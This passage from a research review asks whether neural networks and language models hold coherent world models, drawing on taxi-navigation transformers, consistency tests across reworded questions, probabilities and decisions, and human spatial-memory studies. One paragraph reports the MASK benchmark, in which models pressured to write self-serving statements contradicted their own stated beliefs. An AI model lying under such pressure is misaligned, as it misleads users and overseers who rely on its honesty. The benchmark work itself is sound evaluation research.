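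The control produced a cleaner map than the network did, but not because it included too few mistakes. It probably put false turns in more routes than the network did. In Beckmann and colleagues' version of these trips, 81 percent reached the destination and only 8.5 percent included an illegal turn, so more than half of the failures were rides that stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves. To rule out the possibility that the network has a good map but tracks its position unreliably, the control would have needed to move the taxi's assumed position to an overlapping intersection late in a long ride and continue with turns that are legal there. Neither team reports such a control.

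Unusual trips still don't easily explain one of the original results. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed maps from 50,000 routes between origins and destinations chosen as in training. More than 95 percent of those routes were valid, but the maps were again incoherent. A few percent of 50,000 routes is enough to add many false streets, and the errors may be of the same kind as on the difficult trips. This is a guess, because Beckmann and colleagues concentrated on the difficult trips.

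### Networks trained on shortest paths

The same methods gave very different results for the two networks trained on sensible taxi routes.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection read by a probe | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
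| Exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the compass | 26° | 23° | 18° |
| Difficult trips without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

Both networks have a good sense of direction but a poor map of the streets. The decoding test is fairer to them than the compression test, which uses random walks, because the decoding test uses the kind of rides each network was trained on.

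A lack of training doesn't explain the difference either. The network trained on noisy shortest paths has the same design as the random-walk network and processed more tokens in training, about 8.4 billion compared with 4.7 billion. The difference more likely comes from the routes in the training data. Random walks start anywhere in Manhattan and take every kind of turn, while taxi rides follow sensible routes between the places where people travel. The network trained on exact shortest paths is a weaker comparison because it is also much smaller and had far less data.

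These results seem to contradict the original probes, which identified the current intersection 91 and 92 percent of the time in the same two networks. Part of the gap exists because the two measures differ. The original figures are averages over moments in rides, so busy intersections count more, while the new ones are the share of intersections that individually meet a high threshold.

The method of reading the network matters even more. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path network, a trained probe was right 92.3 percent of the time, in line with the original result, but the average directions were right only 53.9 percent of the time. A probe that learns a separate pattern for each intersection can find the information, but much of it isn't in the simple form found in the random-walk network. A probe tested on recognizing intersections missing from its own training data was right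 50 percent of the time for the shortest-path network, 33 percent for the noisy one, and more than 99 percent for the random-walk network.

The probe's directions were also worse than the average directions for teleportation, succeeding in 20.5 percent of scenes rather than 35.5 percent, even though they were better for reading position. With no edit, the success rate was 2.5 percent. Judging these networks by their high probe scores would therefore overestimate how much of a usable map they had.

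Both networks still seem to have some world model. Over a larger set of scenes, position edits raised teleportation success from 3.8 to 26.8 percent in the shortest-path network and from 6.3 to 31.5 percent in the noisy one, so both make some use of an encoded position. They might have local models that are accurate along busy routes. Comparing teleportation success at busy and quiet intersections would help to test this, but Beckmann and colleagues don't report that comparison.

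*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) found a similar contrast in networks trained on much smaller worlds, grids of 16 places. The places' names changed from one grid to the next, so a network had to work out each layout from a walk in its input. One network learned to continue random walks. Another was given a walk that visited every place once, and learned to write out the shortest path between two of those places.

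The researchers then erased the activations for all past directions at each layer in turn and asked the networks to complete loops. Erasing them in early layers ruined the random-walk network's performance on all but the shortest loops, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards made no difference, because the network had already turned the moves into positions. The shortest-path network depended on the directions through all 12 layers. Further training with random walks in the input helped it handle new grids but didn't change this dependence.

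The random-walk network also switched methods as it saw more of a grid. After two or three steps, it made no errors and tended to reverse its last move, which is always legal. Its accuracy dropped to 71 percent at around 11 steps, then rose above 96 percent after 30, when the bias towards reversing had almost disappeared. A network can evidently have both a rule of thumb and a map, and use them in different conditions. The two networks also learned different tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of their training data.

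### The order in which the abilities appear

Beckmann and colleagues also trained a smaller random-walk network themselves and tested it at intervals.

| Training step | Exact set of legal moves | Compass error | Intersections decoded on at least 90% of visits | Next intersection read by a probe | Difficult trips without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 39% | 33° | 4% | 12% | 3% |
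| 1,500 | 87% | 25° | 9% | 21% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 19° | 71% | 59% | 49% |
| 45,000 | 99% | 19° | 98% | 75% | 87% |
| 300,000 | 99% | 18° | 99.6% | 83% | 95% |

The network learned legal moves and the direction of the goal well before it could reliably tell intersections apart. By step 3,000 the intersection directions gave the right legal moves 98 percent of the time, but only 22 percent of intersections met the decoding standard. At that stage the network had something close to a coarse model, which placed the taxi in a group of similar intersections but often not at the right one. As training continued, the groups spread out, and the network got better at both identifying individual intersections and driving.

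At step 700, the random-walk network had a worse sense of direction than either shortest-path network but gave the exact legal moves for about twice as many intersections. The shortest-path networks therefore don't simply resemble an early stage of its training. Their own training seems to have favoured a sense of direction over detailed knowledge of the streets. The order in which the random-walk network developed these abilities was observed in a single training run, so other networks may learn them in a different order.

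The taxi networks are all transformers of the same general type. Their world has a fixed list of intersections, and each legal move leads to exactly one place. This list let the researchers average the activations for every intersection, check each street against the true map, and supply the correct position when the network lost it. For most subjects a language model can discuss, nobody has a complete list of states or knows which one the model should be representing.

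## Consistency of language models across questions

Even without a list of states to check, researchers can ask a large language model several related questions and see whether its answers are consistent. This works even for the many strong models whose activations outside researchers can't inspect. The seating puzzles that GPT-4 solved but answered inconsistently were an early test of this kind. They were easy to score because three people can sit in three seats in only six ways.

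Suppose a language model has read conflicting reports about whether a textile plant will close. *Paraphrase consistency* means it gives the same answer however someone words the question. *Logical agreement* means that if it accepts that the plant will close, it rejects the claim that the plant will stay open. *Probabilistic coherence* means the probability it gives to a closure equals the one its other probabilities imply. *Agreement between stated beliefs and choices* means that if it puts the chance of a closure at 90 percent, it doesn't advise a worker to count on keeping the job.

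### Repeated and reworded questions

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can get different answers. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test of how well models interpret four decades of satellite images, asked each model 226 questions three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and gave mixed results on 13. GPT-6 Luna gave mixed results on 100. If Luna gives conflicting answers to two wordings of a question, the conflict may therefore come from random sampling rather than the wording.

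Even the best models sometimes make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such prompts, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8 percent.

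Occasional, independent errors could produce a gap of this size. A model that answers each question correctly 97 percent of the time would get all four right only 89 percent of the time. The researchers also built the families from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in a trial, so failures should be more common here than on easy questions in general. Of the wrong answers, 73 percent concerned visual perception. A model that misjudges a picture on one try and not on the next has a problem with its input, which can happen whether or not its world model is fragmented.

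*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models disagreed with themselves 13 percent of the time on average, compared with 22 percent of the time with each other. Self-disagreement ranged from 5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 21 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Average scores were much steadier. When the researchers paraphrased an 18-item questionnaire, the models' scores correlated at 0.99 with their original scores. A model's score on a whole questionnaire can therefore stay stable even when its individual answers vary considerably.

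Features of a prompt other than its wording can also change an answer. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested small models on 2,365 science questions with 32 versions of the prompt, which differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. Two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2-0.5B, averaged about 61 percent accuracy. The number of examples accounted for 73 percent of the variation in accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B but only 4 percent for Qwen2-0.5B, for which wording accounted for 71 percent. Researchers who change several of these features at once can't attribute the result to paraphrase.

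### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested logical agreement by asking whether models can apply the concepts they define. A person who can define a haiku can normally recognize one, and someone who mistakenly thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time. Because human misunderstandings are so regular, a few exam questions can detect them. If a model passes such an exam but still misuses the concept, the researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the facades of Potemkin villages.

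"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After a correct definition, however, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples (guessing would misclassify half) and failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to write or edit an example.

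These errors could come from a consistent misconception or from conflicting notions of the same concept. To find out which, the researchers had each model write an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 percent of the time and o3-mini less than 2 percent. The paper concludes that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea.

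GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves most often but made the fewest errors when editing examples. DeepSeek-R1 got more than half of the edits wrong even though it hardly ever contradicted itself, so the contradiction test barely detected whatever caused those errors.

A model's judgments may also contradict its writing because it is worse at one than the other. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then recognized that it did not rhyme. The model evidently had enough information to reject the word, so it seems more likely that it failed to use that information while writing than that it had two conflicting ideas of rhyme.

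### Probabilities that should add up

Probabilities allow a stricter test. If a hidden fact z has several possible values, the probability of an event X must satisfy the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) · P(X | z)

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, applied this to stories such as the one about the textile plant. Several news sources have reported on whether it will close. Careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. The model sees some sources' track records, but nobody tells it which kind the *Vigoum Gazette* is. By exact calculation, the *Gazette* is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the *Gazette* is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so

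P(close) = 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.029 + 0.278 = 0.307

A model that gave the right figures for the parts but answered 0.40 when asked directly about the closure would contradict itself. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p):

ln(0.40/0.60) − ln(0.307/0.693) ≈ 0.41

Seven recent models answered 1,590 prompts each, and every question went into a separate call, so the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. To separate instability from lasting incoherence, Potash asked some questions in three wordings. If σ² is the variance of the gap across wordings and r̄ is an item's average gap, then

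persistent gap = √( average of r̄² − σ²/3 )

The second term removes the noise left after averaging three wordings, so a model whose gaps only scatter around zero has a persistent gap of about 0.

| Model | Mean gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
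| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean gap varies about 4.5-fold across models and is less than 2 percentage points for the two most coherent. GLM and Gemini have the same mean gap, but Potash attributes GLM's mostly to unstable answers and Gemini's partly to judgments that stay inconsistent under every wording. This contrast is tentative because the intervals for the two models' persistent gaps overlap. DeepSeek's answers fit together almost exactly on most items but consistently failed to fit together on a few.

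All seven models were nearly coherent when a short problem stated every number, because the problem was then a calculation. The gaps were widest when a claim combined several parts and the text described the sources only in words such as "usually". On those items, the mean gap was 0.80 for Haiku and 0.64 for Gemini.

Larger gaps went with larger errors in every model, so a contradiction is a useful warning sign of error. But answers with a small gap can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 log-odds on average, about four times its mean gap. Some of that error arises because "usually" has no exact probability. A model that interprets it as 70 percent when the hidden figure is 85 percent can give wrong answers that are consistent with each other.

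### Stated probabilities and decisions

A model might state coherent probabilities that are unrelated to what it does. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, using four medical tasks and three models: GPT-5 (with minimal and with high reasoning effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate context, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

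If a model's stated probability includes all the information behind its decision, adding the decision to the probability should not improve predictions of the patient's true condition. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Adding the decision reduced the prediction error by 5 to 6 percent on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15 percent for Llama. The models' decisions therefore reflected some information that their stated probabilities left out.

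Rounding could explain some of this inconsistency. Suppose a model's activations distinguish a patient with a 66 percent risk from one with a 74 percent risk, but the model reports 70 percent for both. Its decisions might still differ between the two patients, and it would then fail the test even though it has a single, stable estimate for each.

The researchers also checked whether choices shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They clearly did in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition. In a separate check of whether the probabilities added up, no model was consistently ahead, and models whose decisions matched their probabilities did not always have coherent probabilities.

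Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked how much of a model's behaviour a single number can predict. They put 16 prompts to each model about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Three prompts asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for decisions. Smolin and Wilder assumed that all 16 answers about a case depend on one hidden degree of belief, z. For decision j, the probability p_j of a "yes" follows

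ln( p_j / (1 − p_j) ) = a_j + b_j · ln( z / (1 − z) )

with b_j positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" likelier. On new cases, they inferred z from some of the answers and predicted the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of outcomes correctly 80 to 95 percent of the time. Weaker models were much harder to predict.

Some prompts presented the same decision in three ways. A model might be told to say yes if the probability exceeded one third, to decide given that missing a true case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or to accept or decline a bet that would win two points or lose one. All three should lead to the same choice. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept the bet. These framing effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models examined closely.

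The weaker models' answers still rose and fell together across the framings, which suggests that each model uses the same estimate throughout but converts it into decisions on a different scale in each framing. Such a model could put a patient's risk at 60 percent and still turn down the two-to-one bet without having two conflicting estimates of the risk.

Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers for each case, and it predicted the answers no better. This is evidence against the models having two competing estimates in these tasks. However, the prompts varied the decision and kept the description of the case the same, so little in them would have caused the models to switch between world models.

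Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence of a world model. A rule that estimated kidney risk from age alone would produce one number per patient, and all 16 answers could follow from that number.

### Structure that a model represents and does not use

An experiment with open models shows why behaviour can be a poor guide to what a model represents. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) used small invented worlds in which unrelated words stood for the squares of a grid or the points on a line. The prompt contained a long random walk on the grid or a list of neighbouring pairs on the line. In three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2, the distances between the words' activations came to match their distances in the invented world.

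The models could usually continue the sequence with a valid neighbour when the sequence appeared in their own unfinished reply. They struggled when the same sequence appeared in the user's message, with a few other tokens between it and the answer. Their activations matched the invented world about as well in both conditions, so a worse representation can't explain the difference.

In a harder task, the models also saw examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and had to apply it to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, accuracy was only about 40 percent. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 percent, so those models could learn the rule. Activations for words in the examples reflected the grid less faithfully than activations for words in the walk. Frontier reasoning models had some success but were not reliable.

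Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* if it doesn't help produce the response. An access failure would explain these results, but so would a grid that the models never used, because a model can continue a walk by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it. The 40 percent on the two-step rule suggests the models made some use of the grid, since the walk never jumps two squares at once. The researchers measured the activations without editing them, so they couldn't test directly whether the models used the grid.

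### Contradictions with other causes

Sometimes a model answers a different question from the one in the prompt. Potash asked how likely a battery from a certain factory would be to keep its capacity if technicians charged it slowly, whatever production line it came from. On one item, DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is exactly the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity. The right answer was 0.605. The two numbers differ because technicians had used slow charging mostly on batteries from one of the lines. DeepSeek gave every component of the right answer correctly when asked for them separately, but it seems to have treated a question about an intervention as a question about the records.

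Researchers can also misread a model's answers. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) read small models' probabilities from the first token of each reply. In one run, the label of an answer option was the same as the first token of the Russian word for "true". This inverted the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the run.

A model may also misreport a stable belief. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues credit a model with a belief only if it answers neutral questions about a fact consistently. They then pressure it to lie, for example by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood. Across 1,500 examples, GPT-4o contradicted its neutral answer 44.5 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6 percent. Because the neutral answers agreed with each other, these contradictions are not evidence that the model represents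 the fact in two ways.

Different personas are harder to separate from plural models. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training should produce personas. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it, and each has a recognizable style. If a question's style matches the first author with probability (1 + ρ)/2, a perfect predictor accepts the claim with that probability. In the second author's style, the probability is (1 − ρ)/2. With ρ = 0.6, the predictor accepts the claim 80 percent of the time in the first style and 20 percent in the second.

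More data won't remove this difference, because the predictor is describing the authors correctly. The network could have a single representation of what each author thinks, with the style determining which opinion it outputs. That would be one model of a world that contains people who disagree. Or the network could have two incompatible representations of the subject itself, which would be multiple models. Both would produce the same answers to this one question.

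Reasoning models add another source of variation, because they may work out an answer afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times without stating a probability, then drew several probabilities from each line of reasoning. About half of the variation within a case came from differences between the lines of reasoning. So two answers can conflict because the model weighed the same evidence differently each time. More reasoning doesn't reliably help: when Potash compared different wordings of the same question, the wording that led to more reasoning didn't produce more coherent answers.

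### Consistent answers without a world model

Memorized answers can also agree with each other. If the training text states the capital of France in thousands of ways, a model can answer every paraphrase correctly from stored sentences, without any representation of where France is. Correct definitions are also easy to memorize, which may be why the models in the potemkin study were much better at defining concepts than at using them. Potash guarded against memorization by inventing the names in the stories. Questions with unfamiliar content and several related consequences are harder to answer from memory, but a model that can calculate may work out consistent answers from the prompt each time, without keeping anything between questions.

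A model can be coherent without being accurate. For example, if it gives every claim and its negation a probability of 50 percent, it never violates the rule that the two must add up to 100 percent. When Dragonevskiy trained a small model to avoid contradictions, two of four runs achieved this partly by giving probabilities that no longer tracked the truth. Probes found that some of the failed runs put every probability near 50 percent, while others had extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for wrong probabilities on known facts largely fixed the problem.

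### Errors that would point to plural models

If a language model has several world models, the errors that come from any one of them should be consistent with each other. Suppose it has two maps of a town, both with the market on the west bank of the river. The map it uses for questions in English has the station east of the river, and the map it uses for questions in Russian has the station west of it. The model should then answer yes in English and no in Russian to both "Is the station east of the river?" and "Do I have to cross the river to walk from the station to the market?"

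If a model had no map and answered each question at random, its two answers would be consistent with each other only half of the time in either language. Its answer would also vary when a question was repeated, whereas a model with two maps would give the same answer each time within a language.

The experimenter has to ask the two questions in separate conversations, because otherwise the model could adjust its second answer to fit the first. The experimenter also needs a cue, such as the language, that selects the map. If the map varied at random between conversations, the answers would look like noise even though the model had two good maps.

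Negated questions help rule out the simpler explanation that the model tends to answer yes in one language and no in the other. A model with a map would answer yes to "Do I have to cross the river?" and no to "Can I get there without crossing it?", whereas a model with a bias would give the same answer to both. Access failures should instead produce errors that cluster in long or awkward prompts and disappear when the prompt supplies the missing fact.

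None of these studies has found the full pattern. Rewording noise alone does not explain Potash's persistent gaps, but the gaps vary from item to item, and nobody has tested whether the wrong answers are consistent with one another. Dragonevskiy's results come closest. Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities for the same claim in a Russian and an English format differed by about 13 percentage points on average, and by more than 50 points for 13 percent of claims. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and people's ages, but its typical coherence violation for mountain heights and river lengths was close to the maximum.

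Two different rankings of mountains could produce this result, but so could a model that accepts both "A is higher than B" and its negation, because the measure for each topic combines rewordings with negations. Dragonevskiy also found that the 7B model was nearly certain of most answers, including ones about invented things, so a bias toward answering yes or no is a serious alternative explanation. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by asking the model to order many pairs of mountains in each language. Two stable but different rankings would be good evidence of plural models, while a single ranking with random swaps would suggest one uncertain model.

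## Inconsistency in human spatial knowledge

We say that people know their way around the town they live in without first testing whether their beliefs about it are consistent. When psychologists ask residents for directions, distances and angles, many of the answers are wrong, and some sets of answers couldn't all be true of any town. These experiments give a rough idea of how people would do on the tests applied to networks.

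### Cities, continents and street corners

Reno, Nevada, lies west of San Diego because the coast of California slants eastwards as it runs south. When students in San Diego drew the direction between the two cities, they put Reno to the east. Stevens and Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, found large errors of this kind in three experiments. They proposed that people store the direction between two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state. For other pairs, they proposed, people infer the direction from the units, so they place Reno east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California.

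*A critical review of the allocentric spatial representation and its neural underpinnings* notes that people got many of the other comparisons right, and suggests that a rule about states overrode what they knew from maps. On that account, people had the right information but failed to access it. Stevens and Coupe's account leads to the same wrong answer, but holds that people never stored the direction and used a heuristic to fill the gap.

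People also remember maps as more orderly than they are. In *Distortions in Memory for Maps*, Tversky (1981) showed 215 Stanford students two world maps, and 63 percent picked the false one, in which the Americas lined up better with Europe and Africa. Of 60 students who placed a cutout of South America in a frame, 75 percent turned it upright. Students also misplaced nearby cities. Oakland is west of San Jose, but 71 percent of 94 students put it to the east, as if San Francisco Bay ran due north and south. The errors persisted even when Tversky warned people about them.

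All of these answers could come from a single map that is wrong but consistent. In 1983 Ian Moar and Gordon Bower reported a contradiction that is harder to explain this way. People remember street corners as closer to 90 degrees than they are, so when three streets form a triangle, the remembered corners add up to more than 180 degrees. If the true corners are 50, 60 and 70 degrees and someone shifts each a third of the way towards 90, they add up to 210, and no flat map can contain that triangle. Experience may not reduce the distortion much, since Moar, Hamer and Woods (1983), in *The Role of Grid Schemata in Memory for Large-scale Environments*, found that students drew maps distorted towards a grid, seniors no less than freshmen.

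In *Cognitive Maps, Cognitive Collages, and Spatial Mental Models*, Tversky (1993) describes much of people's spatial knowledge as a "cognitive collage" of remembered journeys, bits of maps, directions and facts, which need not fit together. For example, people judge an ordinary building to be closer to a landmark than the landmark is to the building. But she thinks people have coherent models of simple or familiar places, which record rough spatial relations but not exact distances. Students who had only read a description of a small town or a zoo drew nearly perfect maps of it. They also answered questions from a new viewpoint as quickly as from the one in the text. In the terms used for networks, a person can have a coherent local model of one area and a collage for another.

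### A maze that no flat map can represent

Poor directions might just mean that people have an imprecise map. Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Wormholes in virtual space* with a virtual maze that had impossible geometry. People walked around a real room wearing a headset that showed hedges, a home location and eight objects, such as a cactus and a bookcase. Two "wormholes" moved the walker 6 or 10 metres across the maze and turned the view by 90 degrees, with no visible break. Twenty people learned this maze, and 19 learned the same maze without wormholes.

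People learned the impossible maze about as easily as the ordinary one, needing 1.8 training trials per object compared with 1.6. Half of each group then walked between objects along the corridors. Those in the wormhole group made no errors, and when a wormhole offered a shorter route, they took it on 84 percent of trials.

The other half took shortcuts. When they reached the first object, the hedges vanished, and they walked straight towards where they thought the second one was. On the trials near wormholes, the control group's directions were off by 4 degrees on average and the wormhole group's by 37, close to the 45 expected if they placed the object where the wormhole had led them. Their shortcuts were also inconsistent with each other. The direction from the cactus to the bookcase should be the opposite of the direction back, but in this group such pairs were 75 degrees away from opposite.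 Only one of the 31 people who walked the wormhole maze in this experiment and a second one reported anything odd about the space.

Warren and colleagues conclude that people store a *labelled graph*, with a node for each place, a link of rough length for each known path, and a rough angle at every junction. These labels can be inconsistent. Suppose someone remembers 3 metres from A to B, 4 metres from B to C, and 10 metres from A directly to C. On a flat map, the direct path could be at most 7 metres. The person can still use the graph to choose the route through B, and if the turn at B is a right angle, combining the two steps gives a shortcut of 5 metres. They would notice the conflict only by comparing that result with the remembered 10 metres.

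The graph may also explain why hardly anyone noticed the wormholes. People keep track of their position by adding up their own movements, but when they recognize the cactus, they reset that estimate and so lose the evidence that the cactus has moved. Ericson and Warren (2020), in *Probing the Invariant Structure of Spatial Knowledge*, tested the idea against three rivals in further virtual mazes and again favoured the graph.

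### The case for a map

Other researchers think people do have a map, but a distorted one. Baumann and Mallot (2023), in *Metric information in cognitive maps*, reanalysed the wormhole data. They built a labelled graph of the maze, then used a program to place the maze's corners on a flat surface so that they fit the labels as closely as possible. The resulting map predicted people's shortcuts about as well as the graph did. The map's average error was 15 degrees in the first experiment and 2 in the second, compared with 12 and 6 for the graph.

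On this view, the map is consistent, and the contradictions are between the map and the room. Some corridors are rotated relative to others on the map, so two directions that are opposite on it may not be opposite for someone who takes their bearings from the corridor they are standing in. Baumann and Mallot add that people can also give biased answers by reading an unbiased map in a biased way. Such biased reading might even explain the impossible street triangles.

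Their comparison does not settle the question. The program found two flat layouts, and the researchers kept the one that matched people's shortcuts better, although it fitted the labels worse. They made no such choice for the graph. The map did much better on a statistical score that penalizes complexity, but the difference is almost exactly the penalty for the graph's 80 extra numbers, and neither model's numbers came from fitting people's answers.

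In *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, McAvan and McNamara (2026) found more direct signs of a map. They had 32 people explore two neighbouring virtual rooms that secretly overlapped by a metre, while another 32 explored ordinary rooms. Nobody mentioned the overlap. When people later arranged the objects on a floor plan, those who had explored the overlapping rooms produced a layout closer to that of the ordinary rooms, which they had never seen, than to the one they had walked through. McAvan and McNamara conclude that these people had formed a map that was wrong but followed ordinary geometry.

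The pointing results from the same people are less clear. Some questions had opposite answers in the two layouts, so anyone relying on the ordinary layout should have been off by about 180 degrees. The average error was 82 degrees, close to the 90 expected from random pointing. People may have had a consistent map for arranging objects on a screen but relied on something much less consistent when pointing from one room into the other.

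Maps and graphs can also coexist. Baumann and Mallot give the example of someone who has a proper map of a plaza but remembers the way to the rest of the city only as a sequence of turns. Kuipers (1978) had already described the cognitive map as several kinds of representation that allow for many states of partial knowledge. People may also change their method to suit the place. McAvan and McNamara describe an earlier study in which people's choices in an ordinary maze fitted a search for the shortest path, while in mazes with wormholes they relied more on repeating choices that had worked before.

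### The parity argument

People know their surroundings even though they give answers about them that no single flat map could match. This suggests that similar contradictions in a network's answers don't by themselves show that it lacks spatial knowledge, unless there is a reason to hold networks to a stricter standard.

People would look even worse under strict scoring. In the ordinary version of Warren and colleagues' maze, one person's shortcut directions typically varied by about 28 degrees. Suppose a test asked for each of 30 directions twice and failed anyone whose two answers for any direction differed by more than 45 degrees. If the errors were independent and roughly normal, someone with that spread would pass about once in 5,000 attempts. The compression test for the taxi networks is similarly strict.

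People could lack a flat map of their surroundings and still have something like a map. *Computation and cognitive maps* makes this point about desert ants, whose navigation violates basic assumptions about distance. It presents the cognitive graph as a middle ground between an exact map and no map-like representation.

The argument removes a reason to deny that a network has a world model, but it isn't evidence that the network has one, because a collection of heuristics could produce the same contradictions. We credit people with spatial knowledge because they find their way and have brain cells whose activity encodes their location. The comparable evidence for the taxi network is that it reaches its destinations and that editing its encoded position changes its next move.

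### Where the comparison breaks down

The wormhole maze is impossible as a flat space, but it is a valid automaton because each move from a given place leads to exactly one other place. A person who had learned its paths could pass the compression and distinction tests, which measure only knowledge of which moves can follow, and the people who walked its corridors made no errors. The taxi networks did make errors of this kind, sometimes taking turns that did not exist. The human shortcuts therefore show that people can be inconsistent about distances and directions, but not that they are inconsistent about which streets connect.

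After the shortcut task, Warren and colleagues asked people to draw the maze, and these sketches are the nearest human counterpart to the network's map of Manhattan. The wormhole group drew 72 percent of the paths between neighbouring objects and only 2.5 percent of the possible false ones. The control group drew 81 percent and 5 percent. Both groups left out paths but seldom invented any, whereas the network's map contained many invented streets. The comparison is loose because people drew their own maps, while an algorithm inferred the network's map from its routes. The people were also a selected group, because 13 of the 52 who started the first experiment never learned the maze well enough to take the test.

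People distort angles towards 90 degrees and the locations of cities towards those of their states. *Route effects in city-based survey knowledge estimates* (Krukar, Navas Medrano and Schwering, 2023) notes that many such distortions are consistent and repeatable. Researchers can therefore predict these errors, which is some evidence that an organized representation produces them. But the taxi network's errors are regular too, since it tends to confuse intersections that have the same legal moves, so regularity doesn't neatly separate people from networks.

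People can often repair a contradiction. Tversky cites experiments in which people's judgments became more accurate as they answered more questions about the same place. They may have noticed the conflicts and searched their memory for something to resolve them, as a San Diego student might after remembering how the coast slants. But she points out that the improvement could also come from combining many unreliable judgments, most of which lean toward the correct answer, without anyone noticing a conflict. People in the wormhole maze had plenty of chances to notice one and didn't. When researchers ask a language model each question separately, as Potash did, it can't compare its answers. A fair comparison would show the model its earlier answers and test whether it corrects the mistaken one.

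When a street is closed, people find another way. Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore a virtual maze freely and then asked them to reach targets. The routes and detours they took most often were ones they had never walked while exploring, and they usually chose the shortest. They could not have done this from memorized routes alone. The two taxi networks trained on sensible routes completed few trips once researchers forced detours at a tenth of the turns, so the inconsistency of people's spatial knowledge is a weak defence of them. It is a better defence of the network trained on random walks, which handled far more detours.

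A person and a network can get similar consistency scores for different reasons. The student who misplaces Reno may never have stored its direction from San Diego and may be inferring it from the positions of California and Nevada. The random-walk network has the intersections stored but can lose track of which one it has reached. A low score would not distinguish between these causes, and looking at a map would help only the student.

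## How much coherence attribution requires

The philosopher David Lewis recalls in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he once held three beliefs about Princeton that couldn't all be true. He thought that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He allowed each claim a margin of 20 degrees. If he was right about the two directions, the street and the railroad were at least 50 degrees apart, too far to count as roughly parallel.

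Lewis clearly had beliefs about Princeton. Philosophers explain this in different ways, and their explanations set different standards for a network that contradicts itself.

### Enough coherence to predict behaviour

Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. Davidson argued that we can identify a mistaken belief only against a background of beliefs that are mostly true and mostly fit together. If someone gave a different direction for Nassau Street every time we asked and never managed to walk there, we would have little reason to think they had beliefs about that street.

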